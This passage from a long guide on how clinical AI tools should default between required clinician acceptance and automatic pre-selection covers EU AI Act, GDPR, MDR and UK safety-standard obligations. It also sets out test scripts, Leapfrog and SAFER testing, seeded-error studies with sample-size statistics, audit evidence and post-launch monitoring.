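All four settings could in principle comply, but some would be harder to defend, because Article 14 also requires oversight measures to match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. If the software orders a kidney test by itself and the doctor has until the morning blood round to cancel it, she can easily reverse the decision. But suppose it orders penicillin, and the nurse usually gives the first dose before the doctor reads her notices. A manufacturer would struggle to call that effective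 oversight.

EU data protection law comes closer to requiring human involvement in general. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right, with exceptions, not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it significantly affects them. Software that starts or stops a drug by itself could make such a decision. In a 2023 case about the credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that an automated score can count as the decision if the company that receives the score "draws strongly" on it. The case concerned loans, but it suggests that a hospital can't rely on a routine click approving the software's output to show that a human decided.

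### What manufacturers and hospitals each have to do

The AI Act calls the company that develops a system and sells it under its own name the "provider", which here is the manufacturer. The manufacturer is responsible for most of the design work. It must build in oversight measures where technically feasible, identify any measures the hospital must put in place, and describe them all in the instructions for use.

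Article 26 covers the deployer. A hospital must:

- follow the instructions for use
- assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support
- monitor the system, and suspend it and inform the manufacturer if it may present a risk
- keep the logs under its control for at least six months

The word "authority" matters for defaults. If a hospital's policy says that a junior doctor must phone a consultant before rejecting an AI suggestion, she has little authority to reject one at night, even if the software has a reject button. The six-month minimum for keeping logs may also be too short, because a hospital needs older logs to compare this winter's override rate with last winter's.

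A hospital that changes the default can become responsible for the design of the whole system, because Article 25 makes a deployer the provider if it substantially modifies a high-risk system. The Act defines a substantial modification as a change that the original conformity assessment (the check that a product meets the legal requirements) did not foresee and that affects compliance or changes the intended purpose. Switching between two settings that the manufacturer has tested and documented should not count. Using an integration tool to file the antibiotic drafts automatically might well count if the manufacturer designed the product to require acceptance.

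### Which clinical software is high-risk

The EU already regulates medical devices under the Medical Device Regulation (MDR) and laboratory tests under a parallel regulation. The question-and-answer guidance MDCG 2025-6 explains how these laws work alongside the AI Act. The Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG, 2025), a group of national authorities, published it jointly with the EU's AI Board.

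Whether an AI device is high-risk under the AI Act depends mainly on whether a notified body, an independent organisation that assesses products before sale, has to examine it. OpenRegulatory's *MDCG 2025-6* (2026) explains that most AI devices that need a notified body are high-risk. The AI Act does not change a device's class under the MDR.

The antibiotic tool would almost certainly be high-risk, because the MDR puts software that provides information for treatment decisions in class IIa or higher, and devices in those classes must be assessed by a notified body. Under the MDR, a tool that lists three drugs and one that places an order are both devices, although American law treats them differently. A more cautious default may lower the risk that the manufacturer has to control, but the product is still regulated.

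This test does not cover all software with the same default. A hospital that develops an antibiotic tool for its own patients can often use the MDR's exemption for health institutions, which does not require a notified body. Its doctors could then see the same pre-ticked penicillin without the protection of Article 14, unless the tool is high-risk for another reason.

The guidance also clarifies the difference between the AI Act's "deployer" and the MDR's "user", according to GMP Publishing's *EU Dual Application of MDR/IVDR and AI Act for AI-Based Medical Devices*. The hospital that runs the antibiotic tool is the deployer, while the doctor at the screen is a user. HLC's legal analysis, *EU AI Act and MDR regulate AI-enabled devices*, states that the MDR gives users no regulatory responsibilities. A hospital's EU-level duties to staff and support human oversight therefore come from the AI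 Act.

### The dates after the Digital Omnibus

The high-risk duties were originally due to start in August 2026 for some systems and August 2027 for medical devices. In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to the EU's digital laws. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that lawmakers separated the AI part and fast-tracked it so that the new deadlines would take effect before the August 2026 deadline passed. The changes to the GDPR remained under negotiation. The National Law Review reports that the AI part, now Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline.

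| Systems | New date for high-risk duties |
|---|---|
| Those listed in Annex III of the Act, such as AI used in hiring or credit scoring | 2 December 2027 |
| Products under the safety laws listed in Annex I, including medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

The compliance date for the antibiotic tool is 2 August 2028. Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* and Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus Provisional Deal Announced* both list medical devices among the products with that date. Older documents, including GMP Publishing's summary of the MDCG guidance, still give August 2027, so a buyer should check when a vendor last updated its compliance plan.

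The later date does not apply to all hospital software. Annex III includes systems for triaging emergency patients. A triage tool that is also a medical device could fall under both annexes, and its manufacturer would be wise to plan for December 2027 unless it has firm advice otherwise.

If a high-risk system is already on the market when the Act's duties start, they generally apply to it only if its design later changes significantly. A hospital that signs a five-year contract for such a system in 2027 could therefore use it until 2032 without Article 14 applying. If the hospital wants Article 14's protections, it can write them into the contract, for example by requiring that rejecting a suggestion take no more clicks than accepting it.

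### The proposal to take medical devices out

On 16 December 2025, the Commission proposed amendments to the MDR that, according to HLC, would largely remove AI-enabled devices from the scope of the AI Act. The proposal would move the device laws to a different section of the Act's Annex I. For products in that section, Article 14 and most other high-risk requirements don't apply directly, though the Commission can write similar requirements into the product's own law.

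Industry objects that the AI Act duplicates requirements in the MDR, under which manufacturers already have to manage risk, keep technical documentation and pass a notified body's assessment. The MDCG guidance partly addresses this objection. OpenRegulatory notes that manufacturers can add the AI Act's controls to their existing quality system, documentation and assessment, provided they meet both sets of requirements in full. That reduces paperwork, but the manufacturer still has to do the additional work and the notified body still has to check it.

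European doctors' representatives have objected to the change, which could leave doctors with fewer protections. The MDR does not require a hospital to give them training, authority and support for overseeing a tool. It also contains no explicit right to disregard an output or stop the system, and it does not mention automation bias.

The MDR has no explicit human oversight requirement, but its Annex I partly covers the same subject. It requires manufacturers to reduce the risk of errors in use, taking into account the design of the device, the environment, and the users' knowledge and training. It also ranks risk controls in the same order as ISO 14971, with safe design ahead of warnings. If busy doctors predictably overlook a pre-filled penicillin line, the manufacturer already has to address that hazard, well before 2028. The AI Act adds duties for the hospital and a list of specific abilities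 that an assessor can check for.

The proposal has not become law. The Omnibus dealt with part of the same dispute, and Mondaq describes the result for medical devices as a "partial compromise", unlike the outcome for machinery. HLC considers it unclear whether the more far-reaching proposal will pass. It recommends that manufacturers design for the AI Act's current oversight requirements, partly because human oversight is likely to remain a core principle for these devices either way. Manufacturers are unlikely to regret following this advice for defaults, because most of the properties in the first table would also reduce use errors under the MDR.

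### England's two clinical safety standards

The AI Act does not apply in Great Britain, but British companies that sell their software in the EU must comply with it. The UK has no equivalent of Article 14. In England, the rules that deal most directly with defaults are two clinical safety standards, DCB0129 for manufacturers and DCB0160 for the organisations that deploy their products. NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* describes both as mandatory and gives clinical decision support as an example of what they cover. They apply to health IT in general, including software that is not a medical device and contains no AI.

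According to NHS England's supporting information for the review, DCB0129 requires the manufacturer to manage clinical risk in proportion to the product, maintain safety documents and appoint a clinical safety officer. The safety officer is a registered clinician trained in risk management. DCB0160 requires the hospital to carry out a parallel set of tasks and appoint its own safety officer.

According to NHS England's *Clinical Safety*, suppliers must submit three documents: a risk management plan, a hazard log and a clinical safety case report, which presents an evidence-based argument that the product is safe enough for its intended use. The log must cover each hazard from detection through evaluation and mitigation to monitoring. The documents must also be good enough for the hospital to make its own informed risk assessment.

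A default should therefore appear in two sets of documents, which answer different questions. For the penicillin hazard, they might look like this:

| | Manufacturer, under DCB0129 | Hospital, under DCB0160 |
|---|---|---|
| Setting | Required acceptance. Pre-selection is available for blood tests only | Required acceptance on all wards |
| What makes it safe | The tool blocks penicillin until someone answers the allergy question | Night doctors can open scanned letters from the order form |
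| Evidence | Tests in which prescribers saw deliberately wrong suggestions | A trial on two wards, including night shifts |
| What it assumes | A prescriber answers each draft within 30 minutes | The on-call doctor receives the alert and has time to act |
| When to look again | The model or the form changes | Staffing, local forms or the setting changes |

This system is most likely to fail in the assumptions row. The manufacturer can list "the clinician reviews every suggestion" as a control and leave the hospital to ensure it happens. The hospital can then write "staff receive training". Both logs look complete, but neither organisation has checked whether a doctor with 15 waiting patients reviews the suggestions. A safety officer could catch this by asking for the evidence behind every control that depends on someone paying attention.

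The hospital should also ask which settings the manufacturer's safety case covers. If a product offers three settings and the manufacturer has tested only one, a hospital that chooses another has little evidence to support its choice.

The standards are under revision. The Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC) reports that the review should update them for AI, interconnected systems and new ways of sharing data, and that it builds on 11 focus groups held in 2025. A public consultation ran from 29 June to 11 September 2026, and its responses will inform the revised text, according to NHS England's *Review of digital clinical safety standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*. The existing versions remain in force until NHS England issues that text. It would help a team writing a safety case now to record the default as a separate item, so that it can adapt the document later without reconstructing the decision.

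### Notes written by AI scribes

These standards can affect whether an AI scribe counts as a medical device. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates devices in the UK, recently clarified its position. HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* quotes the MHRA as saying that some products are not medical devices if they are intended solely for transcription, summarising conversations, drafting letters, or suggesting clinical codes "for a clinician to review". This is more permissive than NHS England's April 2025 guidance, under which a product using generative AI to summarise would probably be a device.

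The last few words of the MHRA's description may apply only to suggested codes or to everything in the list. Either way, a scribe that files codes in the record automatically, without review, does not fit the description. A manufacturer that relies on this position should hold codes as drafts, and would be prudent to do the same with notes and letters.

In its guidance, NHS England expects clinicians to check an AI scribe's output and correct it where necessary before taking further action. Required acceptance matches this guidance most closely, because nobody can act on the note until the doctor has accepted it. But the guidance can't ensure that clinicians check carefully, and one who reads quickly could easily miss a wrong allergy or drug.

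When a scribe is not a medical device, no device regulator examines its default setting before hospitals use it. The manufacturer's and hospital's safety cases may then be the only formal review of that setting. The MHRA recommends that users of these products consider carefully what information and practices they need to deploy them safely. The Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB), which investigates patient safety risks in England, has begun investigating scribes in hospitals. In HSSIB's *Our response to the National Commission's recommendations* (2026), interim chief executive Rosie Benneyworth calls scribes an example of technology that is accelerating before people fully understand its safety implications.

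### The National Commission's recommendations

The MHRA set up the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare in September 2025 to advise on new rules. The Commission took evidence from more than 12,000 people and published its recommendations on 10 September 2026. The government accepted all 44 recommendations on 6 October, according to the MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations* (2026). Acceptance does not change the law by itself, so manufacturers and hospitals must still follow the current rules.

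The best-known proposal, described in *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026), would treat new AI models like learner drivers. A new model would first be used under close supervision and tight limits, then get fuller authorisation once it had proved safe in practice. Defaults would be a natural way to set those limits. The antibiotic tool might start with required acceptance at three hospitals, and its manufacturer might later ask to pre-select some orders.

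The first stage would provide only part of the evidence needed for the second. A year of required acceptance would show how often the model is wrong, and that figure would still apply after the change. But it would not show how many wrong suggestions doctors catch when the box is already ticked, which is the number most likely to get worse. The manufacturer would need to test the new setting separately before introducing it everywhere.

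Several other recommendations would affect how organisations choose and change a default:

- **Human factors.** The MHRA should give manufacturers guidance on how people behave with software, covering development, design and testing. HSSIB particularly welcomed this.
- **Planned changes.** Regulators should be able to authorise some changes to AI products in advance. A manufacturer could include changes of setting in such a plan along with updates to the model.
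- **Low-risk classification.** Many AI products in the UK are in Class I, the lowest-risk class, on the manufacturer's own declaration. HTN reports the Commission's view that some may need more scrutiny before use. Such a product could need a notified body in the EU and none in Britain.
- **Continuous monitoring.** Manufacturers should report on performance throughout a product's life, and the MHRA should be able to fine those that break the rules.
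- **Regulatory sandboxes.** The Commission wants wider use of supervised trials of new technology, such as the MHRA's existing AI Airlock.

The public's support for AI came with conditions. The Health Foundation, a charity that did research for the Commission, held workshops in Cardiff, Milton Keynes and York, where the 78 participants regarded human oversight as critical. The wider engagement also identified "meaningful" oversight as a condition. Neither phrase specifies whether a doctor must accept each output or may cancel it afterwards, so the writers of the new rules will have to decide how specific to be.

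The Commission also addressed the worry that requiring a doctor to click mainly shifts blame to the doctor. It proposed shared responsibility, with contracts between manufacturers and healthcare providers that state each side's risk controls and commitments, so that frontline staff are not "left carrying the full weight" of what happens after deployment. For the antibiotic tool, the contract could name who may change the setting, who pays for testing the change, and who monitors the drafts that nobody answers.

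Medical Protection, which defends doctors in legal and professional cases, welcomed the Commission's recognition that clinicians can become a "liability sink" when AI goes wrong. Sarah Townley, its deputy medical director, agrees in Healthcare Management's *'L-plate' style staged authorisations recommended for AI healthcare* that professionals should not answer for risks they cannot realistically manage, but is disappointed that the report was not more specific about reform. The EU has gone further on liability. Its revised Product Liability Directive explicitly treats software as a product, and member states must apply it to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. A patient harmed by a defective tool will then have a clearer claim against the manufacturer, whether or not a doctor accepted the tool's output.

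## Testing the setting before release

A team testing a default has to find out whether the software follows the setting and whether clinicians catch wrong outputs. A tool can pass one test and fail the other. The software may hold every order until a doctor accepts it, but doctors may accept a penicillin order without noticing the patient's allergy. Or doctors may catch every wrong suggestion in a trial, but a later update may send the pharmacy drafts that nobody accepted.

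The two tests also produce different kinds of results. If the software sends even one order that nobody accepted, it has failed, and the team should fix it before release. Clinicians will always miss some errors, so the team has to estimate how many and decide whether that number is acceptable.

### Scripts for the antibiotic tool

A test script lists the steps to take and the result to expect. The scripts below assume required acceptance and the 30-minute expiry from the sample requirements. For each script, the tester creates a fictitious patient with pneumonia and no active antibiotic and waits for the tool to draft an order.

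| Script | Steps | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Close the window | Close the form without answering, then reopen it | The pharmacy has no order. The draft is still "proposed" and keeps its original expiry time |
| Accept in bulk | Add oxygen and a blood test, then press "Sign all" | The oxygen and the blood test go through. The antibiotic stays "proposed", and the form shows that it still needs an answer |
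| Let the session time out | Leave the draft open until the screen locks, and log in again after 31 minutes | The pharmacy has no order. The draft has expired, and the on-call doctor has an alert |
| Log in with another role | As a nurse without prescribing rights, try to accept by mouse, Enter key and keyboard shortcut | None of these works, and the draft stays "proposed" |
| Install an update | Record every setting, install the update and repeat the other scripts | Every setting has its old value, any new kind of action is off, and the other scripts still pass |
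| Restore a backup | Make a backup, change the setting, reject the draft, then restore the backup | The newer setting applies before anyone can log in. The rejected draft does not return, and the pharmacy receives nothing |

The tester should check the pharmacy system and the nurse's drug chart as well as the doctor's form, because a draft can look unanswered on the doctor's screen even after a copy has gone to the pharmacy.

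Closing a window and timing out are worth testing because many programs save unfinished work when a session ends. This is helpful for a half-written note, but an unfinished order might be submitted if the programmer used the same function to save and to submit. The role script should also include a change of user halfway through, since ward staff share computers. If a doctor walks away and a nurse logs in, the doctor's draft should not open with an active "Accept" button.

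Teams may easily forget about backups. Suppose a hospital moves the tool from pre-selection to required acceptance on Tuesday, after a near miss. On Thursday a server fails, and the IT department restores Monday's backup. This brings back pre-selection, although nobody chose it, and the hazard log still describes required acceptance.

A seventh script should accept a correct suggestion in the normal way and confirm that exactly one order arrives at the pharmacy. Without this script, a tool with a broken connection to the pharmacy could pass nearly every check in the table because it never sends anything.

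Testers should try the update and the backup on a separate copy of the EHR. They should run the other scripts there first, then warn the pharmacy and the on-call doctor before repeating those scripts in the live system, because its settings may differ from the copy's.

Software can run many of these scripts automatically. *SimClinician* (Cenacchi, Cao and Richards, 2025) describes a program that operates a mental health dashboard through a web browser, pressing the same buttons a psychologist would. Such a program can repeat a script hundreds of times after each update, which helps find faults that appear only occasionally.

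A simulation can't show how real clinicians would respond. Cenacchi and colleagues ran 480,000 simulated decisions, based on 276 interviews, and report that a confirmation step raised acceptance of the AI's output by 23%. But their program changes an override into an acceptance if the override's probability falls below a "friction" threshold, so the increase at least partly reflects their own assumptions.

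### The Leapfrog test of live systems

The Leapfrog Group, a US nonprofit founded by large employers and other buyers of health care, tests whether hospitals' live EHRs warn prescribers about dangerous drug orders. *Comparing the effectiveness of a medication knowledge base product as designed* (Co, Strasberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that almost 3,000 hospitals took the test in 2024. Each hospital enters 10 to 14 fictitious patients into its EHR, with their ages, diagnoses, allergies and laboratory results. A prescriber then enters a set of test orders within a time limit and records any warning or advice that appears. Each hospital gets a slightly different set of orders, which makes it harder to prepare by setting up warnings for only the tested orders.

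Leapfrog Group's *2026 Leapfrog Hospital Survey* (2026) describes a test with eight categories of orders. Seven contain dangerous orders, such as a tenfold overdose of a heart drug or a drug that is unsafe for a patient with kidney failure. The eighth contains harmless combinations that should not trigger a warning, so a hospital loses marks for warning about everything. The test also checks for false reports, and a hospital that claims to have seen warnings where none should exist gets no valid result and must wait 120 days to try again.

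To fully meet the standard, a hospital must get at least 60% of the test orders right, and its prescribers must enter at least 85% of inpatient drug orders through a computer system that checks for errors. The share of hospitals that met the standard rose from 66% in 2018 to 90% in 2025, according to Leapfrog Group's *New Leapfrog Hospital Safety Grades Show Significant Improvement in Patient Safety Nationwide* (2026).

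Average scores have risen more slowly. Becker's Hospital Review's *EHRs have slightly increased safety performance over the last decade* gives averages of 53.9% for 2009 and 65.6% for 2018, and Co and colleagues put recent scores at about 75%. The pass mark is 60%, so a hospital can meet the standard while its EHR misses many dangerous orders. The results page lists any potentially fatal order that went through without a warning, but one such order does not cause a hospital to fail.

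### The product as shipped and the product in use

Co and colleagues used the Leapfrog test to compare Medi-Span's factory settings with hospitals' modified versions. Medi-Span is a drug database that supplies the rules behind an EHR's warnings. The researchers first tested it outside any EHR, with every alert switched on, and then looked at the scores of 358 hospitals that had used it between 2017 and 2019.

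| Unsafe orders that triggered a warning | Factory settings | Hospital average, 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Drug unsuitable for the patient's age | 100% | 22% |
| Drug unsuitable for the patient's diagnosis | 100% | 36% |
| Single dose too high | 100% | 81% |
| Drug the patient is allergic to | 100% | 97% |
| Wrong route, such as a vein instead of a muscle | 50% | 95% |
| Potentially fatal orders | 100% | 81% |
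| All categories together | 94% | 66% |

Individual hospitals scored from 24% to 100% that year. The brand of EHR explained about 0.1% of the variation, after allowing for features such as the hospital's size. Local choices probably explain much more. Hospitals can switch off types of alert, raise the dose that triggers an alert, or fail to record the facts an alert depends on, such as whether a patient is pregnant.

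The comparison favours the factory settings because none of these categories penalised needless warnings. A hospital that turned on every warning would score well but might exhaust its doctors. Two of the five researchers work for the company that makes Medi-Span. Hospitals did better than the product on wrong routes, perhaps because some had removed the dangerous option from the order form. Some order forms, for example, offer vincristine only as an injection into a vein, because this cancer drug can kill if it enters the spinal fluid. Removing the option is safe design in the sense of ISO 14971 and needs no warning.

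Hospitals in the same organisation can also differ widely. Co and colleagues cite 2024 results from a health system whose 16 hospitals used the same EHR and drug database but scored between 26% and 89%. A group that tests the antibiotic tool at its main hospital can't assume that the tool behaves the same way at its other hospitals, so someone should run the scripts at every site.

### What Leapfrog leaves for the hospital to test

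The Leapfrog test checks whether a warning appears, not whether the doctor acts on it. Co and colleagues cite a study by Leung and colleagues in which preventable drug harm was 43% lower for every 5% increase in a hospital's score. That is some evidence that the score matters, but the relationship can't hold across the whole range. If "5%" means five percentage points, raising a score from 60% to 90% would cut such harm by an implausible 97% or so. Hospitals with high scores probably also do other things well, which may explain part of the difference.

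The test also does little to help the man with pneumonia. Leapfrog no longer scores allergy warnings because hospitals consistently did well on them. Its test patients still have allergies, but the hospital types them in as part of a profile, so none appear only in a scanned letter.

A hospital can use this method with its own fictional patients. For the antibiotic tool, one patient might have a penicillin allergy in the allergy list, another might have the allergy mentioned only in a scanned letter, and a third might have failing kidneys. A fourth should have no complications, to check that the tool makes an ordinary suggestion without extra warnings. For the patient with the scanned letter, the tool should not suggest penicillin until the doctor answers the allergy question. Co and colleagues recommend testing AI tools for ordering drugs in a similar way, at least once a year and perhaps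 more often.

These tests should not reward a hospital for blocking as many orders as possible. Leapfrog Group's *Guidance for the 2025 Leapfrog CPOE Evaluation Tool* (2025) recommends a hard stop, which prevents the order and allows no override, only when a drug is absolutely ruled out, such as vincristine injected into the spinal fluid. A common antibiotic that strengthens the blood thinner warfarin should trigger only an alert, because the doctor may have good reason to prescribe both and monitor the patient.

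When a hospital offers its Leapfrog result as evidence, a reviewer should ask for the category scores, not the letter grade. The grade combines 32 measures, including infections and patients' opinions. *Florida AG sues Leapfrog over ‘bogus’ hospital grades* (LaPointe, 2026) reports that the state's attorney general has sued Leapfrog, accusing it of deceiving patients by passing off unvetted penalties as expert-backed grades. That dispute over the grades doesn't show that the drug-order test is unsound.

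### The SAFER guides

ONC, the US office that certifies EHR products, also publishes eight SAFER guides, which hospitals use to assess the safety of their own EHRs. For each recommended practice, a hospital rates itself on a five-step scale from "not implemented" to "fully implemented". Since 2022, Medicare's administrators have required hospitals to attest each year that they have reviewed the guides. A hospital can attest truthfully even if its review finds that it follows few of the practices.

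ONC's *Computerized Provider Order Entry with Decision Support* (2025) contains the practices most relevant to a default:

- Test decision support before launch, and again with test patients in the live system before clinicians use it.
- After any change to decision support or a major EHR upgrade, retest existing rules as well as new ones.
- Run a test such as Leapfrog's on the live system every year.
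- Test AI used for ordering drugs every year.
- Enter drug allergies as structured data before anyone places an order.

The last practice would prevent the problem with the scanned letter if staff always followed it. The yearly AI test is not frequent enough on its own. If a vendor updates its model every month, 11 of the 12 versions could go live between tests. A hospital can avoid this by treating each model update as a change to decision support, which calls for a retest.

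None of the guide's eight practices specifies whether an AI suggestion should require the user's acceptance or be preselected. A hospital could therefore give itself the top score on all eight under any of the four settings.

ONC's *Organizational Responsibilities* (2025) recommends designating staff for testing and makes AI safety a shared responsibility of the AI developer, the EHR vendor and the hospital. Sharing responsibility works only if each task is assigned to a named party. The developer might run the seven scripts on every new version, the EHR vendor after every upgrade, and the hospital at each site before release.

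### Simulated use with seeded errors

To find out whether clinicians catch wrong suggestions, a team has to show them some and watch what they do. The established method comes from usability engineering. Under IEC 62366-1, the international usability standard for medical devices, manufacturers identify the mistakes users could make and the harm that could follow, test early designs to find problems, and then test the finished design with representative users. The FDA's 2016 human factors guidance describes a similar process and recommends realistic conditions, at least 15 participants from each group of users, and a close look at the cause of every serious mistake.

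Fifteen participants are enough to find common problems. If one user in ten presses a confusing button by mistake, there is a 79% chance that at least one of the 15 will do so. For a problem that affects one user in 20, the chance is only 54%. Tests of this size give a poor estimate of how often doctors miss wrong suggestions.

The standards also predate much of the concern about AI. The MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Pilot Programme Report* (2025) concludes that the British edition of IEC 62366-1 and related guidance do not fully address automation bias, loss of skill or over-reliance on an AI's explanations. A manufacturer could show that every doctor can find the "Reject" button without testing whether they use it when they should.

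Seeded errors fill this gap. In a test of the antibiotic tool, each prescriber might treat 30 fictitious patients, three of whom get a deliberately wrong output:

- The tool suggests penicillin, and the patient's allergy appears only in a scanned letter.
- The dose is too high for the patient's failing kidneys, and the kidney function appears beside it.
- The form displays "No interactions found" next to levofloxacin, an antibiotic that can cause bleeding in patients on warfarin, and the patient takes warfarin.

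A doctor would detect each of these errors differently. She has to look for the letter but only has to read the kidney result, and she has to doubt a reassuring message to catch the interaction.

The team should decide before the test what counts as a miss. A simple rule is to count a miss when the participant signs the wrong order unchanged. A doctor who replaces a wrong order for penicillin because she prefers another drug has avoided the harm by luck, so the team should ask participants afterwards why they rejected a suggestion.

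The other 27 patients show how often doctors wrongly change or reject a correct suggestion. This matters because a doctor who rejected every suggestion would catch all three errors. Some participants should also treat the same patients without the tool, since doctors make some of these mistakes without AI.

### What 60 chances can show

If 20 clinicians each meet three seeded errors and together miss 18 of the 60, the miss rate is 30%. With a sample this small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 43% (a 95% confidence interval).

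The hypothetical hospital in the error calculation gets 400 wrong suggestions a year. At a 30% miss rate, 120 of them reach patients, which matches the 70% catch rate assumed there for required acceptance. But the interval runs from about 80 to 170. If a hospital reports only "30%", whoever has to accept the risk won't see this uncertainty.

Even if nobody misses any of the 60 errors, the true miss rate could still be about 5%. If the true miss rate is *p*, the chance of no misses in 60 independent attempts is (1 − *p*)⁶⁰. This equals 0.05 when *p* = 4.9%, so any higher rate would produce a perfect score less than one time in 20. Dividing 3 by the number of attempts approximates this limit, and here it gives 3/60, or 5%.

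The same shortcut works for tests of the AI itself. In the MHRA pilot, a tool that drew its answers from national guidelines produced no invented content in 436 medical questions, while a baseline model produced invented content 23 times. The tool was clearly better, but its true rate of invented content on questions like these could still be up to about 0.7%.

These calculations wrongly treat the 60 chances to catch an error as independent. A careful doctor will tend to catch all three errors, and a hurried one will tend to miss all three. In the extreme case, six doctors miss all three and the other 14 miss none. That also makes 18 misses out of 60, but each doctor's second and third errors add no information, so the test has produced only 20 independent observations.

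Statisticians adjust for this with a "design effect", which for *m* errors per clinician is 1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*. Here *ρ* is the correlation between one clinician's answers, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (always the same). Dividing the number of chances by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent chances. With three errors per clinician and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 2, so 60 chances provide about as much information as 30 independent ones.

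| Correlation within a clinician | Equivalent independent chances | Plausible range if 18 of 60 are missed | Upper limit if none is missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 20% to 43% | 5% |
| 0.5 | 30 | 17% to 48% | 10% |
| 1 | 20 | 15% to 52% | 14% |

If no clinician misses an error, the team can't estimate the correlation from the data and has to assume a value. Recruiting more clinicians is therefore better than showing each of them more errors. At a correlation of 0.5, ten clinicians who each see six errors provide only about 17 independent chances to miss one, while 60 clinicians who each see one error provide 60.

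Misses can also cluster on one error. If all 18 misses concern the scanned letter, then 18 of 20 doctors missed that error and nobody missed the other two, and the 30% average describes none of the three. The team should report the miss rate for each error separately and use several versions of each type, so that the result doesn't depend on one unusually obscure letter.

Comparing two settings takes a larger test. In the invented example, doctors caught 50% of wrong suggestions with pre-selection and 70% with required acceptance. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, a team needs about 90 independent responses to wrong suggestions under each setting. If each clinician sees three wrong suggestions, and responses from the same clinician have a correlation of 0.5, that means about 60 clinicians per setting. Many hospitals can't recruit that many, which is a good reason to expect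 the manufacturer to run the test.

### Why doctors do better in a test

People who know they are taking part in a safety test look for errors. Telling them about the risk doesn't remove automation bias, as the prescribing experiment with medical students showed, but it probably makes them more careful than on an ordinary shift.

The test also contains too many errors. Three in 30 is 10%, whereas the invented tool is wrong in 4% of cases. To match that rate, each doctor would have to treat 75 patients, which could take hours. After a doctor finds one planted error, she may check everything that follows. The team can vary the order of the errors between participants and compare how often doctors catch the first error they meet with how often they catch later ones. If the catch rate rises sharply after the first error, the rate for the first error is the better guide to how doctors will behave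 on a ward.

It is also harder to concentrate on a real ward. The MHRA pilot monitored an AI tool's use at two hospitals and found a pattern of over-reliance at one. Fatigue, time pressure, distraction and the clinicians' level of experience contributed. A test in a quiet room on a free afternoon removes most of these factors. The team can restore some by testing at the end of a shift, setting a realistic time limit and interrupting participants with phone calls.

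It also helps to tell participants that the study is about the whole order form, provided they have agreed to learn some details only afterwards. The patients should always be fictitious, because a planted error that a doctor misses in a live record could affect a real patient.

Even a well-designed test can't reproduce the months of mostly correct suggestions that lead doctors to stop checking, so the measured miss rate is more likely to be too low than too high. Participants should practise first, because new users may overlook something when they don't know the screen, which would raise the measured rate.

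The team should set the acceptable miss rate before it sees the results. If it waits, it will be tempted to accept a rate of 30% just because that was the result. If the miss rate for the scanned letter is high, the team should change the design, for example by adding the compulsory allergy question, and test again.

### What a BS 30440 certificate covers

External auditors in Britain can use BS 30440, a standard for validating health care AI. *Validation framework for the use of AI in healthcare* (Sujan, Smith-Frazer and colleagues, 2023) describes the standard's 18 assessment criteria, which cover five phases of a product's life: inception, development, validation, deployment and monitoring. Each criterion has clauses that an auditor can check against the developer's evidence. The standard also applies to AI products that are not medical devices, which would include some AI scribes.

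Hospitals can require suppliers to hold a certificate of compliance with BSI's *BS 30440:2023*. The standard mainly covers clinical benefit, performance, safe integration into clinical work, ethics and fair outcomes. Sujan and colleagues add that human factors are part of all five of its phases. An auditor could therefore reasonably ask how clinicians respond to wrong outputs.

Neither overview mentions a clause that sets how much control clinicians have by default. A certified product might ship without required acceptance, so a buyer should ask the supplier which clause the auditor applied to the default and what evidence the supplier gave.

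Products built on a general-purpose language model raise another problem, because BS 30440 assumes that the supplier knows or can find out how the model was designed. Sujan and colleagues write that suppliers who can't explain a bought-in model would not comply unless they could build an "assurance wrapper" around it, and that the standard does not yet address this. If the antibiotic tool uses such a model, the auditor should ask how the supplier dealt with the gap in the standard.

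In the United States, Leapfrog's scoring rules and the SAFER guides are public, but neither addresses whether a clinician reviews an AI suggestion before it takes effect. Federal EHR certification covers who can activate decision support. If a vendor cites another accreditation, the auditor should ask for the wording of the accreditation's requirement on human review and which product version the assessors examined.

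### The evidence an auditor should ask for

An auditor should ask for evidence from the live system, because a certificate describes the product, not the hospital's configuration that patients are exposed to. Medi-Span's 94% and the hospitals' 66% show how much the two can differ.

| Claim | Evidence to ask for | What is not enough |
|---|---|---|
| The tool uses required acceptance | The current settings, exported from the live system at each site | A screenshot from the training system |
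| No order goes ahead without acceptance | Script results for the current version, with pharmacy records | A statement that the vendor tested it |
| Clinicians catch wrong suggestions | The test plan, what participants knew, and results by clinician and by error | A survey in which clinicians say they trust the tool |
| Only authorised people change the setting | The log of changes, matched to entries in the hazard log | A written policy |
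| Staff can switch the tool off at any hour | A timed record of a drill at night | The vendor's support number |

The auditor should also watch someone run at least one script. The bulk-acceptance script is a good choice because it takes a few minutes and can reveal that required acceptance works like pre-selection.

Finally, the auditor can pick 20 antibiotic doses that nurses recently gave and trace each one back to the order, the person who accepted it and the suggestion behind it. Starting from the doses is important because the tool's log of accepted suggestions would not include an order that went to the pharmacy without anyone accepting it.

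## Monitoring the setting in use and deciding when to change it

A setting that passes every test before release can still protect patients less a year later. The vendor may update the model, or the hospital may extend the tool to a ward with older and sicker patients. Working conditions can change too, for example when the hospital adds another pop-up to the same form or shortens appointments. Doctors may also check the tool's outputs less once they have learned that it is nearly always right.

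After launch, a hospital needs to keep measuring how often the tool is wrong and how often clinicians catch its errors, neither of which an ordinary activity log shows.

### An AI scribe in real use

The MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026) covers seven AI products that the UK regulator studied with their developers between April 2025 and March 2026. It concludes that manufacturers should not treat human oversight as a "fixed" safety control, because people may check a tool's output less carefully as they come to trust the tool.

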